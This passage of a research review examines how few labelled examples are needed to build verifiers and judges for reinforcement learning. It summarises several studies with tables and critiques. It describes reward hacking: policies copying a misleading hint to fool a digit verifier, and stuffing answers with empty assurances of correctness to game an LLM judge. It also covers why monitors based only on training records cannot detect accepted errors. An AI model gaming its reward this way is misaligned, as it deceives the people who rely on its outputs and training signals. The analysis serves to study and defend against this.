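$G$ is the group of right answers, $H$ the accepted wrong answers and $N$ the rejected ones. Each $s$ is the gradient of that group's log-probability, the direction to move the parameters to make the group more likely. The second term is never negative. If the gradients stay the same, it grows with $q$, because accepted errors contribute more of the reward as $q$ rises. The first term is positive when learning to prefer right answers to rejected ones also favours accepted errors over right answers. It can also be negative and limit the accepted errors.

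In the simplest case, a prompt has three possible answers, one of each kind, and each has its own logit. The first term is then −1 and the second is $2q$, so $q$ grows only if more than half of the accepted answers are already wrong. When answers share parameters, the threshold can be lower. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, $q$ started at 30% and grew during training, while accuracy first rose and then fell. When $q$ started at 10%, accuracy and reward both rose, and when it started at 50%, accuracy fell throughout.

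They also tested a language model with half a billion parameters on replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong before them. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepts and 40% wrong answers that it rejects. A model that reproduced this mixture would give the verifier a false positive rate of about 43%. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of all answers were right, so its false positive rate was above 99%. The hint made this exploit unusually easy to find, so such a large rise may not be typical.

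### From no labels to ten

A verifier with no training on the task may add nothing. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated household robots. At each step, the policy proposed 16 actions, a verifier judged each one five times, and the robot carried out the action with the highest average score. On the LangR benchmark, the policy succeeded on 65% of tasks without a verifier, 64% with an untrained one and 71% with a fine-tuned one. On a second benchmark, the success rates were 44%, 44% and 49%, respectively.

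The untrained verifier may have been somewhat informative. The policy on its own took its most likely action, while the verifier had to choose among random samples, some of which were probably worse. Still, it failed to use the good samples, even though ten samples contained at least one correct action 89% of the time, by another model's estimate.

Singhi and colleagues went from no training to fine-tuning the verifier on about 4,500 successful demonstrations for one benchmark and 6,500 for the other. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a failed version of each demonstration and explained whether each action was correct, so the verifier also learned from a stronger model's judgments. When a cheaper model did this instead, the LangR result was 69%. The verifier only chose actions at run time, and the policy was never trained on its judgments.

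*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) compares zero labels with ten. In its SelfSuite system, an agent based on GPT-5.5 reads its environment's rules and tools and three unlabelled tasks. It then writes one to three judges and a passing threshold, all of which stay fixed. When the judges reject an attempt, the agent tries once more, and the second attempt replaces the first only if the judges clearly prefer it.

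Each of the ten labels records whether the agent succeeded on one practice task. A program uses six of the labels to propose changes, such as dropping a judge or moving the threshold. It adopts the changes only if they improve agreement with the other four labels without increasing either kind of error. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five repeats.

| Agent | τ²-bench (customer service) | AppWorld (use of apps) | Both |
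|---|---|---|---|
| Without SelfSuite | 74.4 | 78.4 | 76.4 |
| SelfSuite, no labels | 78.4 | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| SelfSuite, ten labels per environment | 79.2 | 89.6 | 84.4 |

The gain without labels is 6.0 points (95% interval −0.3 to 12.3). The labels add 2.0 points (interval 0.2 to 3.8) and did not lower the result in any repeat. Asgari and colleagues call this added gain small but consistent.

The 2.0-point gain is weaker evidence for the labels than it looks. Each benchmark had 125 tasks over the five repeats, so the gain amounts to five more successes, one on τ²-bench and four on AppWorld. The labels changed the judges in only one of the five environments, a retail one in τ²-bench. In both AppWorld environments, the judges already agreed with all four checking labels and stayed as written, so four of the five extra successes came without any change to the judges. The runs without labels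 used newly written judges in each repeat, so the difference may come from better or worse drafts, or from chance.

The judges written without labels were also very strict. In single runs on four environments, they passed between 6% and 64% of tasks, while the agent succeeded on 66% to 90%. In a system that only retries rejected attempts, a wrong rejection leads to an extra attempt. If these judges supplied the training reward, they would often reject every attempt in a GRPO group, and that group would produce no update.

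### Two hundred labels and many unlabelled questions

With a few hundred labels, developers can train a verifier instead of only adjusting one. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, tried this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct:

1. The model answered 200 mathematics problems, and a comparison with the reference answers marked each solution true or false.
2. A second copy of the model learned to predict these marks.
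3. The first copy answered 100,000 problems without labels, and the verifier judged about 35,000 of the solutions to be correct.
4. They kept roughly the most confident tenth of these and fine-tuned the first copy on them, together with the labelled problems.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| 200 labelled problems | 26.6% |
| The same 200 and all 100,000 solutions, unfiltered | 25.6% |
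| The same 200 and all solutions judged correct | 27.4% |
| The same 200 and the most confident tenth | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labelled problems | 30.6% |

The filtered data did about as well as 15 times as many labels. With 500 test problems, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so only the larger differences are meaningful. The pattern was similar in a second experiment, on questions about images, where 200 labels plus filtered data gave 54.1% and 2,000 labels gave 54.5%.

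The count of 200 labels leaves out the validation set. Kato and colleagues used 500 more labelled problems to decide when to stop training and to choose the cut-off of one tenth, so the method used 700 labels in all. They justify the 200 with a sample-size formula, $n \approx z^2 p(1-p)/\varepsilon^2$, which gives 196 for $z = 1.96$, an accuracy $p$ of 0.5 and a margin $\varepsilon$ of 7 percentage points. So 200 labels are enough to measure a verifier's accuracy roughly, but a margin of 7 points in either direction would hide many of the errors that matter in training.

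This was also a single round of supervised fine-tuning. The verifier marked a fixed set of solutions once, so the policy had no chance to learn what the verifier accepts. Kato and colleagues suggest using the verifier as a reward for reinforcement learning, but leave this to future work.

### The comparison still to be made

To measure how much one labelled example helps a model write a reward, researchers would have the same model write one specification without the example and another with it, train identical policies on each, and test both on new labels. None of the studies discussed so far does this. Dhole compared rubrics written with and without physicians' examples but trained no policy on them. The experiments that trained a policy on one labelled problem don't test this either, because no model wrote the reward.

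Two earlier results, each using about ten labels, come closer. In ZeroCoder, ten labelled problems increased the gain from training, but they were used only to readjust a rule that people had designed. No model used them to write a specification. Li and colleagues did use labels to help write rubrics, by fitting their rubric instructions to published papers, but they did not train a comparison policy on rubrics written without those papers.

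A useful comparison would test several drafts for each number of examples, because SelfSuite's results varied with the draft. It would also need labels for answers from late in training, when a gap in the specification does the most damage.

### True rewards for part of the data

Labels can also supply some of the rewards while the policy trains. *MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives true rewards to answers for 20% of the training questions and predicts the rest with a graph neural network. The network links each new question to similar labelled ones and uses their recorded answers to predict the new answer's reward. The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks for two Qwen2.5 models.

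| Rewards used in training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards on 20% of questions, the rest discarded | 62.72 | 75.67 |
| True rewards on 20%, predicted rewards on the rest | 68.10 | 77.02 |
| True rewards on all questions | 70.47 | 79.12 |

Training on the labelled questions alone brought the larger model to 95.6% of the fully labelled score. Adding predicted rewards for the unlabelled questions raised this to 97.3%, the figure Luo and colleagues emphasise. The predictions therefore closed only 39% of the remaining gap for the larger model, compared with 69% for the smaller one. When the larger model's own confidence supplied the missing rewards instead, the model scored 72.55, about three points below the run that discarded the unlabelled questions.

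A noise test raises doubts about why the smaller model gained so much. Luo and colleagues flipped each predicted reward with a fixed probability. Flipping half of them makes the predictions worthless, with $J = 0$, yet the score fell by only 1.01 points. It was about 4.4 points above the run that used only the labelled questions, so roughly four-fifths of the gain did not depend on correct predictions. When 70% of the predictions were flipped, so that they favoured wrong answers, the score fell by 10 points. Earlier experiments found that random rewards can improve Qwen models, which may explain the gain that remained when half the predictions were flipped. The method also added 2.6 and 3.0 points on two Llama models, which makes a purely Qwen-specific explanation less likely, but the noise test did not cover them.

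Despite the worry about drift, the frozen predictor's accuracy stayed between 74.9% and 77.3% in these runs while the 3-billion-parameter policy trained for 410 steps. The policy evidently did not learn to exploit the predictor in that time. True rewards on a fifth of the questions may have helped prevent that exploitation.

### A few true answers for the judge

Rentschler and Roberts needed far fewer labels to keep a judge useful. In their main experiment, a person wrote one question for the whole dataset, "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability that the model itself assigned to "Yes". Qwen3-4B-Base's score on grade-school mathematics rose from about 30% to over 90%, closely tracking a run with true rewards. Much of that rise may have come from learning to present answers properly, as in other runs with Qwen base models.

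With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer must be correct and to repeat the final answer many times. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

Rentschler and Roberts then gave the judge the true answer on a fraction of the prompts. With 10% of prompts, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The dataset has about 7,500 training problems, so 1% would be about 75 labels if the judge received the same answers each time. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

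Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is the form of the reward. It is the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes", so a confident "No" lowers it sharply. If an empty assurance raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward rises by 0.59. If the judge can see the true answer and gives a wrong one a probability of 0.001, that answer earns 6.9 less than a right one with a probability near 1. Their version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the difference keeps its full size. A prompt with a true answer can then count for about twelve times as much as one without. The same 1% might have less effect with rewards of 0 and 1, or with the usual scaling.

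### Auditing accepted answers

Collecting more verdicts from a faulty verifier cannot reveal its mistakes. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two situations with the same verifier and policy, one where every accepted answer is right and one where some are wrong. The rewards, updates and training records are identical in both, so no monitor that relies on them alone can distinguish the two situations. No automatic correction based on those records can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of right answers. A person or a second judge who reads the answers can help, but only by adding information about correctness that the verifier did not supply.

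One remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers during training by obtaining their true labels. The method finds the parameter change that would make the audited errors less likely, then removes the part that would alter the overall acceptance rate. Accepted answers are either right or wrong, so if the acceptance rate stays the same, any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to accepted right answers.

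On the digit task, ordinary GRPO reached 2.2% accuracy. Accuracy was 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a random quarter were. The formal guarantee requires audits to cover every error the policy can produce, which a random quarter does not. Partial auditing probably worked here because copying the hint was the main way to fool the verifier, so each audited error helped to correct the others. If a policy had many unrelated exploits, each audit would help to correct fewer other errors.

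Auditing a quarter of accepted answers requires many more labels than writing a verifier from ten examples. But the audit labels cover the policy's current answers, so they can reveal an exploit that did not exist when the verifier passed its first test.
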